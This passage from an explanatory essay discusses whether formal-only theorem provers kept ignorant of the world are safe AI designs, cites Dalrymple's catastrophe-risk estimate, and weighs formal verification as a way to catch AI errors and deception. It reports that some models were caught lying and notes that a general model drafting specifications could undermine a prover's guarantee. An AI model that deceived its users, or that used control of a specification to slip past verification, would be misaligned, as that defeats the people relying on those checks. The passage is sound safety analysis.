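Both points about AlphaZero can be true. A system that has never encountered people has no knowledge to use against them, but it also has no reason to care about them, so its safety depends on its staying ignorant. A formal-only prover that gradually learned about the world from its tasks could end up knowing as much as a general model without whatever good influence human literature has. Shah had a similar worry about a vastly capable STEM AI. Keeping a prover ignorant therefore works better if it does small, abstract jobs and is then shut down than if it runs for years on real problems.

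How far to rely on good values instead is a separate question. Dalrymple still puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% to 8% and calls that unacceptable. The interviewer, Vals, objected that many people had caught Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Dalrymple praised, in lies and mistakes, and that much of the argument rests on impressions. Dalrymple would also keep the proof check. One recommendation is to trust AI agents to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, and to use formal verification to catch the remaining errors and deceptions.

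A designer could try to have both by using a general model to turn an engineer's request into an abstract theorem, and a prover with no information about the physical world to prove it. But the general model would have information about the grid, the engineer and the prover, and would control the specification on which the guarantee depends. Withholding that information from the prover would add little protection unless people, or a much simpler program, checked the specification.
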